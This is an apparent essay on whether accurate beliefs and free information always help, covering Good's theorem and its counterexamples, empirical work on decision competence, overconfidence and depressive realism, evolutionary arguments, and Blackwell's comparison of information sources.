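Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* considers what happens if Carl learns the result in secret. Rosa still thinks he is ignorant, so she plays Bottom. Carl gets 3, and Rosa gets nothing because her belief about him is false. When Carl learns openly, he changes Rosa's move, which is part of his own situation, so Good's proof doesn't apply.

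Knowledge can also hurt sellers. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this could happen in the used car market. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a customer and $8,000 to the dealer, while a bad one is worth $4,000 to a customer and $3,000 to the dealer. If neither can tell the cars apart, an average car is worth $7,000 to the customer and $5,500 to the dealer, so they can agree on a price in between. But if the dealer can tell them apart and the customer knows this, the customer won't pay more than $7,000 for a car that may be bad, and the dealer won't sell a good one for less than $8,000. Only the bad cars sell, for $4,000 at most. Wheeler notes that dealers get around this problem by certifying their cars and offering warranties, but that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also help.

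In 1971 another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, pointed out that public information can destroy insurance. For example, two farmers might know that a river will flood one of their fields, and think each field is equally likely to flood. The dry field will yield a crop worth 100 and the flooded field nothing. If they agree to share the surviving crop, each is sure of 50. But if they both hear a reliable forecast before they agree to share, the farmer whose field will stay dry has no reason to do so. Judged before the forecast arrives, each farmer then has an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a sure 50, which is worse for anyone who dislikes risk. If a farmer's utility is the square root of the value of the crop he ends up with, his expected utility falls from about 7.1 to 5.

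Good's proof relies on the agent being able to ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. The unlucky farmer can't do this, because nobody will insure him any more. The same forecast would be harmless once the farmers had signed a contract, and it might be very useful if there was still time to harvest the crop. A farmer who heard it in secret could also profit by offering to share only if his own field was going to flood.

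### When a belief changes the outcome

William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. Suppose a climber who thinks he has a 40 per cent chance really does have a 40 per cent chance, because his doubts make him hesitate. A climber who thinks he has a 90 per cent chance jumps more boldly, and really has a 60 per cent chance. The second climber is more likely to survive, although his belief is less accurate.

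Loewer answers the case of Harry by pointing out that he would have done just as well to learn about the crash. That answer doesn't work for the doubtful climber, who may know everything about the leap, including the fact that confident people jump better, and still have only a 40 per cent chance of making it.

Sometimes more than one belief would be accurate. If everyone who is sure of passing a test passes it, and everyone who is sure of failing it fails, then whichever belief a person holds comes true. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, a post on an internet forum, discusses the claim that many beliefs are like this. In these cases a person can pick the more useful belief without losing accuracy.

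The climber's overconfidence can hurt him when he has other options. Suppose he could also walk down by a long route that 70 per cent of climbers survive. He will choose the leap because he thinks it gives him a 90 per cent chance of surviving, when the real chance is 60 per cent. A climber with accurate beliefs would walk. The false belief helps only when he has no choice but to jump. Even then, it probably helps by keeping him steady, and a climber who had trained himself to stay calm at bad odds might not need it.

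Knowledge can also make an option less enjoyable. Schwarz adapts an example from Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) about someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She likes suspense, so she would prefer the novel. If she first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, she will prefer the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel.

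Wheeler describes the standard reply that defenders of Good's theorem give to cases like this. They say that in apparent exceptions, learning has a hidden downside, which the agent simply has to weigh against the benefit of a better choice. Bradley and Steele agree that the plot summary has a downside, because it lowers the value of reading the novel. Counting this downside saves the theorem. But Schwarz notes that the reader learns both who the villain is and that she now knows who the villain is. Her knowing spoils the book. She could avoid the price of a newspaper by picking up a copy that someone left on a train, but she can't have this accurate belief without spoiling the novel.

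Testing something can also change it. Costello used up his match by lighting it to see whether it worked. *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss 2026) gives the example of checking a car's fuel gauge before betting on how much fuel is left, when you have to start the engine to read the gauge and that burns some of the fuel.

Pruss asks when Good's theorem covers experiments, in which the agent makes something happen rather than only learning what is already the case. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and you can bet on the next toss. Good's theorem applies to an offer to tell you how the previous toss landed, but it doesn't apply directly to an offer to toss the coin an extra time, because without the extra toss there is no result for you to be ignorant of.

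Pruss's solution is to add a third option, in which someone performs the experiment but you don't learn the result. He assumes that the experiment doesn't affect your bets if you don't learn the result, so this option is exactly as good as having no experiment. He also assumes that learning the result changes neither the result nor what your bets are worth given the result. Good's theorem then implies that learning the result is at least as good as not learning it, and therefore at least as good as having no experiment. Pruss admits that the argument has a gap. On some views of quantum mechanics, observing causes a certain kind of event, so nobody could perform the experiment without observing the result, and the third option wouldn't exist. He suspects that this problem is merely technical but isn't sure.

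Some of Schwarz's other counterexamples involve people who predict what you will do. In one, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. If you pick without evidence, you will get the dollar. Before you pick, a friend who saw where she put it offers you a note naming the box, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If you read it, you will follow it, and your chance of getting the dollar will drop to 90 per cent. Once you have read the note, you can no longer pick without evidence.

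Another of his examples is a version of Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a clear box containing $1,000. You may look inside the closed box before you choose, and she knew this when she made her prediction. People who look will take both boxes whatever they see, so she will have left the closed box empty for them. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates about the world, will therefore refuse to look. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, would take both boxes anyway, so they have nothing to lose by looking.

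### When the agent may learn badly

Good's theorem requires people to be certain that they will update their beliefs properly, and Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that reasonable people shouldn't be certain of this. Psychologists have found that people commonly misjudge evidence, and anyone who knows this should suspect that she does too.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong, so she plans not to bet. Someone offers to tell her how the first toss landed. Knowing this can't help her, because the tosses are independent. But if the first toss landed heads, she might commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90 per cent confident that the second will land tails, and bet on it. By her present probabilities, that bet would lose her 50 cents on average. So if there is any chance that she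 will make this mistake, she should refuse to hear the result.

In a second version the coin may be biased in either direction, so the first toss is useful evidence. Ann now thinks that if it lands heads, the second toss has a two-thirds chance of landing heads too. She can make a mild bet that wins or loses $1, or a wild bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates properly, she will make the mild bet, which is worth 33 cents on average. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90 per cent confident, she will make the wild bet, which loses $2 on average by her present probabilities. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90 per cent, where the two bets look equally good to her.) Ann should refuse the information if she thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that she will overreact.

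Neth thinks this explains some sensible habits. Teachers grade papers without looking at the names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier marks. Investors avoid checking their shares every day in case they react to small fluctuations. Ann and these people need only have reason to fear that they will misjudge the evidence, even if they wouldn't actually do so. They fear that true information will make their beliefs less accurate.

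A person can end up with less accurate beliefs without making any obvious mistake. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes a clock with no markings and one hand, which points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 in order around the face. A woman who glances at it from a distance can rule out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, for example, she can tell only that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the hand is at an even number, and she is wrong. The same thing happens at every position, because odd and even numbers alternate around the clock. Suppose she can bet on odd or even, winning 40 cents if she is right and losing 60 cents if she is wrong. Without looking, she would decline the bet, but if she looks, she will accept it and lose every time.

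The glance raises her credence in the hand's true position from a quarter to a third. But she is betting on whether the number is odd or even, and her credence in the correct answer to that falls from a half to a third. If she knew exactly what her evidence was, she could work out the position and bet correctly, because only a hand at 1 leaves 4, 1 and 2 open. Good's proof assumes that agents know what their evidence is, but philosophers disagree about whether people always do.

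### Vague probabilities and dislike of risk

Many philosophers think a rational person's uncertainty can be too vague to express as a single probability. Bradley and Steele show that such a person may be willing to pay to avoid free evidence. For example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it at random. You can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is a half, so the bet has an expected utility of 1.

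Now suppose you learn which urn the coin has picked. That urn might contain only black marbles, none, or any number in between. Your probability for black spreads from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, as it would have with the other urn. Statisticians call this "dilation". The expected utility of the bet now lies anywhere between −1 and 3. If your rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, you will refuse the bet and get nothing. You can foresee this, so you should be willing to pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* also argues that people with vague probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

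Wheeler uses a similar case to object to the standard reply about hidden drawbacks. Learning which urn the coin picked takes no time or money, spoils no pleasure and provokes no opponent, yet a person who follows this rule would still rather not know. Wheeler is right that the case has no hidden drawback of the usual kind, but the loss depends on the rule for choosing as well as on the vague probabilities. Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that excludes an option only if another is better by every probability in the person's range. Under their rule, the person may avoid the evidence about the urn but never has to.

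A person with precise probabilities can run into the same trouble if she is especially cautious about risk. Under Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows such caution, a person values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, this function might be the square of the chance, so small chances of large gains count for little.

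We can describe Ye's example with a die. Bet A pays 2 if the die lands on one, 1 if it lands on two or three, and nothing otherwise. Bet B loses 1 on a one, pays 4 on a two or three, and pays nothing otherwise. An agent who follows the cautious rule values A at about 0.28 and B at about 0.14, so she would choose A. Someone then offers to tell her whether the die landed on three or lower. If it did, she will value A at about 1.11 and B at about 1.22, so she will switch to B. If it didn't, both bets pay nothing. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to choosing B, which she now thinks is worse, so she refuses it. Someone who maximised expected utility would prefer B from the start, and the information would not make them worse off.

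Ye proposes a weaker principle that covers people like the cautious woman. An observation gives an agent more plans to choose from. Without a weather forecast, you can only plan to take an umbrella or not to take one. If you are going to see a forecast, you can also plan to take one only if rain is forecast. Since the old plans are still available, more informative evidence is always at least as good as less informative evidence, provided that the agent is certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. The cautious woman could listen safely if she were sure that she would stick to A whatever she heard. Her difficulty, like Ann's, is with what her future self might do.

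### Is accuracy itself ever to blame?

We can separate accuracy from the ways people acquire it by imagining someone who wakes up with accurate beliefs about everything her choice depends on, without anyone else being able to tell. In her position, most of the people in these examples would do at least as well as before. The traveller would catch his train and Carl would get his 3. Ann would know how the second toss would land, and the cautious woman would pick the right bet for each roll of the die. Their cases count against correcting only one of two errors, letting other people find out what you know, or acquiring evidence that you may misread or that covers only part of the question. Such cases can still matter a great deal in practice, since people usually learn things one at a time and often in public.

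The climber and the novel reader are different because their own beliefs help determine how well their actions turn out. Full and private knowledge would still make the climber hesitate, and it would still spoil the book for the reader. These cases count against accuracy itself, but only where nothing else, such as training, could produce the same effect as the false belief or the ignorance.

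## Do people with more accurate beliefs get more of what they want?

Ordinary people often misread evidence and learn things piecemeal, so Good's theorem doesn't settle whether accuracy helps them. Psychologists and economists have tested this by measuring how accurate people's beliefs are and then looking at how their lives or businesses turned out.

### Good judgement and bad outcomes

In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) gave decision-making tasks to people aged 18 to 88 in Pittsburgh. One task measured how closely people's confidence in their answers matched their accuracy. Others tested whether people gave consistent estimates of risks, whether rewording a question changed their answer, and whether they kept putting money into something just because they had already spent a lot on it.

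The same 360 people also ticked which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, had happened to them, usually within the last ten years. The researchers counted only outcomes that could have happened to a given person, since someone who never flies can't miss a flight. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers allowed for social and economic status.

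The same team later looked at each outcome separately, in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). Of the 41 outcomes, 33 were less common in the half of the sample with better scores, and on average an outcome was 7.5 per cent less likely in that half. Among the exceptions, the better scorers were more likely to have owed over $5,000 on a credit card and more likely to have got lost while driving.

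It is hard to tell from this whether good judgement prevented the bad outcomes. Poorer people had much lower scores (the correlation was −0.52) and also had more bad outcomes. When the researchers controlled for age and status, about three-quarters of the outcomes were still more common among people with lower scores, but most of the differences shrank. They also measured status crudely, by which community organisation had recruited each person. Intelligence might explain part of the link too, although Parker and Fischhoff found in 2005 that teenagers with better scores took fewer risks, even when they controlled for two measures of cognitive ability.

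Another problem is that the outcomes came before the tests, so perhaps being evicted makes people reason worse. This is less likely if people's scores stay much the same for years. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence*, which tested people at 19 and again at 30, supports the view that the tests measure something lasting.

Even if good judgement does prevent bad outcomes, accurate beliefs may be only part of the reason. The calibration task measures epistemic rationality, but avoiding the sunk cost fallacy depends on choosing well, and someone with perfectly accurate beliefs could still fail at that. To better isolate the effect of accurate beliefs, researchers could train some people in calibration alone, leave others untrained, and compare their lives ten years later.

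### What managers' mistakes cost

Businesses are easier to study in one respect, because a manager's forecast and the result are both numbers. *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) uses a survey of American managers about their firms' future sales. Their forecasts were not too optimistic on average, but the managers were too sure of them. They also overestimated how much recent trends would continue, so they were too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad.

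Barrero then built a mathematical model of firms run by managers like these. In the model, the managers overreact to ups and downs, hiring people they soon don't need or laying off people they will have to replace. In an earlier version of the paper, Barrero estimated that a typical firm would be worth 1.9 per cent more if it hired a manager without these biases. This is an estimate from the model rather than an observed gain, so it depends on the model being right about how managers turn their forecasts into decisions.

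*A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* uses a similar method on Italian firms and finds the opposite bias. The managers reacted too little to new information, so a manager whose forecast was too high one year tended to forecast too high again the next. These errors distorted the firms' investment considerably, but in the model they reduced the firms' value only slightly.

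Misjudging the chance of rain led to large losses only when the error was large. The same is true of a bakery choosing how many ovens to have. If ten would be best, it probably won't lose much by having nine or eleven, because the tenth oven barely pays for itself, but it would lose a lot by having two or thirty.

In *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy*, Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues used 25 years of records from more than 1,000 large Japanese firms to compare each firm's profits with its forecasts for the national economy. Profits tended to be lower both when forecasts were too high and when they were too low. We would expect this if accuracy itself is useful. If optimism were good for business, only the low forecasts should have gone with lower profits. Every firm was predicting the same economy, so the pattern did not arise simply because firms in unpredictable industries had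 a harder number to forecast. But a well-run firm might still forecast better and also earn more for unrelated reasons.

### Is it good to think too well of yourself?

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that some false beliefs are good for people. They said most people think too highly of themselves, overestimate how much they control, and expect too much of the future. They thought these "positive illusions" help people stay happy, cope with stress and work hard. Psychologists had often treated an accurate view of oneself as part of mental health.

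In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) pooled results on self-enhancement, meaning an unrealistically positive view of oneself, from 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. They looked separately at how people felt, which they called personal adjustment, and at what others thought of those people.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with self-enhancement | Number of people |
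|---|---|---|
| Well-being, as people reported it themselves | 0.18 | 117,141 |
| Well-being, as others judged it | 0.12 | 4,760 |
| How favourably strangers rated them | 0.11 | 3,633 |
| How favourably people who knew them rated them | −0.04 | 7,201 |

So self-enhancers were somewhat happier and made a slightly better first impression, which didn't last. (The correlation of −0.04 is too close to zero to show that people disliked them.) These effects are small. A correlation of 0.18 means that self-enhancement accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in well-being between people.

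Critics have complained that most of these studies asked people to rate both themselves and their own happiness, so anyone who gives flattering answers to every question will look like a happy self-enhancer. Friends, relatives and others also judged self-enhancers to be better off (second row of the table), which partly answers this criticism. In the six sound studies where mental health experts were the judges, the correlation was 0.25. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later well-being even after the researchers accounted for earlier well-being, though the effect was again small (0.14). The link is therefore more than a habit of giving flattering answers, although none of this evidence is as good as an experiment.

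It is less clear that the *falseness* of these beliefs does any good. Most of the studies had no independent measure of what people were really like, so a woman who says she is a better leader than most may be right. Dufner and colleagues looked at 25 studies that compared people's views of themselves with test scores or other people's ratings, and found about the same correlation with well-being, 0.20. But suppose two men are equally bad at chess, and the one who thinks he is good is happier. He may be happier just because he thinks well of himself, and a man who thought equally well of himself and really was good at chess might be just as happy.

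Whether an inflated self-view helps people get what they want also depends on whether they want status or want to be liked. People who overrated their own competence or assertiveness came across as more assertive and higher in status (a correlation of 0.21), but slightly less warm and trustworthy (−0.10).

### Are depressed people more realistic?

If illusions keep people happy, unhappy people might have fewer of them. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported an experiment in which students pressed a button, or didn't, and then judged how much control they had over a green light. When the button did nothing, students who weren't depressed tended to think they had some control, while depressed students judged their control more accurately. Psychologists called this "depressive realism", and the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser" went into textbooks.

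Later work has found little support for depressive realism. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 review by Moore and Fresco that pooled the evidence and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations between depressed people and others. A difference of that size would be about one point on a standard IQ test.

In a preregistered study, *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with 246 online workers and 134 students. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, people chose in each of 40 rounds whether to press a button, then saw whether a light came on. For some, the light came on a quarter or three-quarters of the time whatever they did, while others had some real control. Among the students, depression made little difference to how much control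 they thought they had. The more depressed online workers *over*estimated their control, the reverse of the 1979 result. Depression also had no effect on how well people guessed their own scores on an intelligence test.

Where depressed people have been more accurate, the reason may be that they act less, rather than that they see through illusions. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, argue that the effect is partly due to depressed people pressing the button less often. If a light comes on 75 per cent of the time whether or not anyone presses the button, someone who presses in nearly every round will often see the light come on afterwards, but will rarely find out what happens when she doesn't press. Someone who presses in half the rounds can compare how often the light comes on with and without a press.

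Other studies suggest that depressed people are too pessimistic. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, people with more symptoms of depression had lower expectations of being chosen as a teammate, and their actual popularity did not explain this. Across all participants, expectations were barely correlated with how often others chose them (0.06). In *Dense repeated sampling reveals impaired hierarchical integration of metacognitive confidence*, Phon-Amnuaisuk, Teckentrup and colleagues (2026) followed 162 people for eight weeks while they rated their moods and played a phone game in which they judged which of two patterns had more dots. People with more symptoms were less confident in their answers, with correlations of about −0.25, and seemed to need more evidence before saying they were sure. Few participants were seriously depressed, and the researchers found no sign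 that low confidence came before low mood or the other way round.

Healthy people's illusions may also be weaker than Taylor and Brown thought. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that having a choice rarely made people more hopeful unless it actually improved their chances. Psychologists had long believed that simply having a choice, such as picking your own lottery ticket, makes people feel more likely to win.

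Some philosophers have relied on depressive realism anyway. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* calls the evidence controversial but uses it to argue that irrational beliefs can help people act, and that giving them up can sometimes bring on mental health problems. That may be true in particular cases, but the argument now has to rest on evidence like that of Dufner and colleagues, who found real but small benefits.

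### How overconfidence could evolve

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a model in which natural selection favors overconfidence. This could help explain why so many people are overconfident, even if overconfidence leads to bad decisions.

Two animals find a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c* from fighting, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each animal claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly. In the simplest version, each overestimates its rival's strength by a fixed amount half the time and underestimates it by the same amount the other half.

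Suppose this amount is 10. An animal with an accurate view of its own strength meets a rival that is 5 points weaker. Half the time the rival looks 5 points stronger, and the animal walks away from a prize it would have won. If the animal instead overestimates its own strength by 10 points, this cancels out any overestimate of the rival, so it never walks away from a weaker rival. Its mistakes are now all claims it should not have made. For example, if it underestimates a rival that is 15 points stronger, it will claim the prize, and it will lose the fight if the rival claims it too.

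Claiming more prizes wins more of them but also causes more fights, so overconfidence is an advantage when the value of the prize (*r*) is large relative to the harm from fighting (*c*). In the simple version of the model, a population ends up entirely overconfident if *r* is more than one and a half times *c*. If *r* is less than a third of *c*, underconfidence can take over. In between, overconfident and underconfident animals can coexist, and accurate ones can also persist if the errors about rivals are small enough.

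Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors vary in size along a bell curve, which is more realistic. In these, overconfidence wins whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times what an animal loses by fighting, and underconfidence wins below that. Accuracy wins only exactly at the threshold. The harder it is to judge a rival, the larger the best bias. None of this depends on bluffing, because the animals in the model can't see how confident their rivals are.

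But the animals in the model follow a crude rule. They claim the prize when they think they are stronger, without considering how valuable the prize is or how much a fight could hurt them. A cleverer animal could judge its own strength accurately, notice that the prize was large, and risk a fight with a rival that looked a little stronger. Rivals can't see how confident it is, so it could act just as the overconfident animal does, except where something else would work better. Johnson and Fowler partly concede this. They point out that overconfident animals behave *as if* they were weighing up a risky choice, and suggest that overconfidence is a simple substitute for that harder calculation. So the false belief is useful because it makes up for a bad way of choosing, much as the traveller's mistake about his train made up for his mistake about the trip to the station.

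The model is a plausible explanation of why people might be overconfident, but it isn't a reason for anyone who can do the calculation to be overconfident. Johnson and Fowler warn that a bias that helped in the past may now do harm, for instance in wars, where the losses from fighting may be far larger relative to the prize than they once were.

False beliefs can also spread because they benefit a group. In the simulations in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents evolve mistaken beliefs about the payoffs of a game that lead them to cooperate. An agent who suddenly saw the true payoffs could still get more for herself than before by exploiting her neighbours, at least in the short term.

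### Does "fitness beat truth"?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, makes the much bolder claim that we don't see the world as it is at all, because natural selection has shaped our senses to keep us alive and reproducing. On his "interface theory", what we see is like the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide what is going on inside the machine.

Hoffman's earlier evidence came from computer simulations with Justin Mark and Brian Marion. According to the summary in *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), agents that responded only to payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to how much of a resource was there. For example, suppose an animal needs some salt but not too much, and can see only two colours. If it sees low-salt water as blue and high-salt water as red, both colours will include some water that is bad for it. If it sees healthy water as blue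 and unhealthy water as red, it will always know what to drink.

But the second animal is right when it sees blue and takes the water to be healthy, so it would be strange to call it deluded. It has swapped one accurate distinction for another that is more useful. This example is no more an argument against accuracy than the example of the person counting grass in Harvard Yard.

In 2021 Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and others published a proof they called "Fitness Beats Truth". *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) explains that the proof compares two kinds of animal. A "truth-first" animal uses its senses to work out the most likely state of the world, while a "fitness-first" animal uses them only to get the highest payoff. In the model, the fitness-first animals always drive the others to extinction.

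For example, suppose a thirsty animal can drink from one of two pools. The first has a 60 per cent chance of being clean, which would be worth 10 to the animal, and a 40 per cent chance of being poisoned, which would be worth −20. The second is certainly muddy and worth 3. The truth-first animal concludes that the first pool is clean, since that is most likely, and drinks from it. The fitness-first animal weights each value by its probability, gets an average of −2 for the first pool, and goes to the muddy one.

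But the truth-first animal lost because it treated a 60 per cent chance as a certainty, not because it cared about the truth. An animal with a credence of 0.6 that the pool was clean would have had a more accurate belief in the sense used here, and would have chosen the muddy pool. *$n$ Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) notes that the fitness strategy uses Bayesian estimation, the standard way of working out such probabilities.

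*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) makes a different objection, that the theorem is circular because it amounts to the claim that evolution favours whatever improves fitness, with no guidance on which features of the world an animal should detect to be fit.

The theorem also assumes that payoffs stay fixed. Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that real animals have many goals and can't rebuild their senses each time their goal changes. Such an animal does better with senses that track the world itself, because it can then work out what is useful for its current goal.

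A small example from Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, shows why the number of goals matters. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, but its example is small enough to check by hand. Adapted to berries, it goes like this. A berry may be red or green and large or small, so there are four kinds, all equally common. There are three tasks an animal might face:

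- telling red berries from green ones
- telling large berries from small ones
- telling large red and small green berries from the other two kinds

If the animal only ever faces the first task, it can ignore size and still get every answer right. An animal that noticed more could do worse. Suppose an animal can recognise small red berries and small green berries, but sees all large berries as the same. It takes in more about the world than the animal that sees only colour, yet it gets the first task right only 75 per cent of the time.

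But with any two tasks, an animal can get full marks on both only if it tells all four kinds apart, which in this small world means seeing everything there is. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also confirm Good's result that an animal never does worse by adding new distinctions to the ones it already makes, provided that the new ones take no extra resources and it responds to them in the best way.

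*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* reaches a similar conclusion about bees, bats and other animals that have to find their way around. It argues that "fitness needs truth" because vision needs an internal model that matches the real layout of things. Shortcuts may still be good enough for some purposes.

### Where accuracy pays most

Brains use energy to make distinctions. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models animals that are harmed by their mistakes but must spend resources on the processing needed to avoid them. As they evolve more efficient ways to process information, they make finer distinctions. But if their environment is complex and its complexity grows faster than their brains improve, they are likely to stall when their perception is just beginning to become detailed, and to remain somewhat inaccurate because greater accuracy would take too many resources.

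People change jobs, move house and take up new hobbies, and a fact they learned for one purpose often helps with another. Accurate beliefs should therefore be more useful to people than to an animal that does the same few things all its life, and more useful to someone who makes many different decisions than to someone whose days are all alike.

The benefit of accurate beliefs probably also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how much control the person has. In the Pittsburgh study, once researchers had allowed for age and status, good decision-making seemed to do most to prevent outcomes such as being evicted, losing a home to foreclosure, quitting a job within a week and collecting five or more speeding tickets. Bounced cheques and bankruptcy had more to do with being poor. Someone who can't afford the rent may foresee the consequences and be unable to prevent them.

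Small errors do the least harm when little depends on them. A man who wrongly believes he is the best singer in his choir may be slightly happier for it, and if he only sings on Sundays, the belief won't hurt him. If he quits his job to sing for a living, he could lose his house because of it.

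## Does knowledge serve good and bad goals alike?

Good's proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility doesn't depend on what the agent wants. It applies equally to someone trying to cure malaria and someone trying to spread it. The stronger amplifier claim is that knowledge makes agents better at pursuing whatever goals they have, good or bad, and leaves their final goals unchanged.

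We can test whether knowledge makes people more effective whatever their goals by comparing people with good and bad goals and seeing whether it helps both. Philosophers have argued about this question since Plato. To test whether knowledge also makes people's goals more moral, we would have to track their goals as they learn.

### From Plato to Kant

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, the travelling teacher Hippias says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that the two are different kinds of men. Socrates asks him who would be best at lying about three times seven hundred. Someone who can't multiply might try to lie and say 2,100 by accident. Only someone who knows the answer can avoid it every time. So the person who is best at telling the truth about arithmetic is also best at lying about it, and Socrates argues that the same is true of geometry and astronomy.

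Socrates then argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster. If justice is a skill like running, a man who does wrong on purpose must be a better man than one who does wrong by mistake. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't accept it either, but neither of them finds the error.

The same problem comes up in the first book of the *Republic*. Polemarchus says that a just man is useful for keeping other people's money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer best at landing a punch is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever knows how to protect people from a disease is also best able to give it to them secretly. He concludes that a just man who is good at guarding money must also be good at stealing it, and Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

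If justice were only a skill, just people would also be good at acting unjustly. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that justice also requires wanting the right things. Another is to say that justice is a special kind of knowledge, which nobody who had it would misuse. Socrates usually favoured the second answer, but it applies only to knowledge of what is good, and he didn't claim that arithmetic or medicine makes people honest.

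In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why ordinary knowledge can produce opposite results. Fire can only heat things, but medicine can produce either health or illness, because a doctor who understands health also understands its absence, even though medicine is mainly about health. She can't produce both in one patient at the same time, so something other than her knowledge has to determine which she produces, and Aristotle says this is desire or choice.

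He also thought Socrates's mistake in the *Hippias Minor* was to treat a liar as someone who is *able* to deceive, rather than someone who chooses to. Hippias could therefore have agreed that Achilles and Odysseus were equally able to lie and still called only one of them a liar.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the ability to find and carry out the means to any aim "cleverness". He considers it admirable if the aim is good and mere villainy if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good aim, so a wicked person can't have it. This doesn't show that knowing more improves anyone's aims, because Aristotle reserves the term "practical wisdom" for people whose aims are already good, and a clever criminal who lacks it can still plan a robbery.

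Immanuel Kant begins the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, judgement and self-control can do great harm in someone whose will is bad. Kant writes that coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous, and also makes him seem more abominable to us. Like knowledge, coolness makes him more dangerous by helping him carry out his plans. Later in the book, Kant says that the instructions a doctor needs to cure a man and those a poisoner needs to kill him are equally good for their respective purposes.

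These examples apply best to knowledge of facts. Knowing the dose at which a drug stops the heart helps both someone who wants to avoid that dose and someone who wants to give it. Practical skills are often harder to use for the opposite goal. A surgeon who has spent twenty years repairing heart valves hasn't practiced damaging them unnoticed, and most people who could break a leg don't know how to set one. The examples also don't show how much people with different goals gain from the same fact, and we need some mathematics to work that out.

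### Information that is better for every goal

David Blackwell's method of comparing sources of information applies to people with different goals as well as people with different decisions to make. We can describe a source by how likely it is to give each signal in each state of the world. For example, a weather forecast might predict rain on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones.

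One source is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if someone who had only the first source could imitate the second by randomly scrambling the first source's signals. Suppose Maria sees the 80 per cent forecast, and Tom sees one that is right only 60 per cent of the time. Every morning Maria could roll a die and reverse her forecast if she rolled a one or a two. Her scrambled forecast would be right 60 per cent of the time on both wet and dry days, just like Tom's.

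Blackwell's theorem is that one source is more informative than another exactly when every agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well with the first, whatever its goals and available actions. One direction is easy to prove. Maria could follow any plan Tom has for using his forecast by rolling her die first, and she would get the same results on average. She might also have a better plan that uses her forecast unscrambled. So if they share a goal, she can't do worse than Tom, whatever that goal is.

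The other direction is harder to prove. Blackwell showed that if no amount of scrambling would turn source A into source B, some agent would do strictly better with B. The proof uses the set of all plans that someone with source A could follow, where each plan is described by how likely it makes each action in each state of the world. This set has no gaps or dents, because a person can mix any two plans by tossing a coin. If source B allows a plan outside this set, we can draw a flat boundary between that plan and the set. The numbers that describe the boundary can serve as utilities, and an agent with these utilities would prefer the plan that needs B to every plan that A allows.

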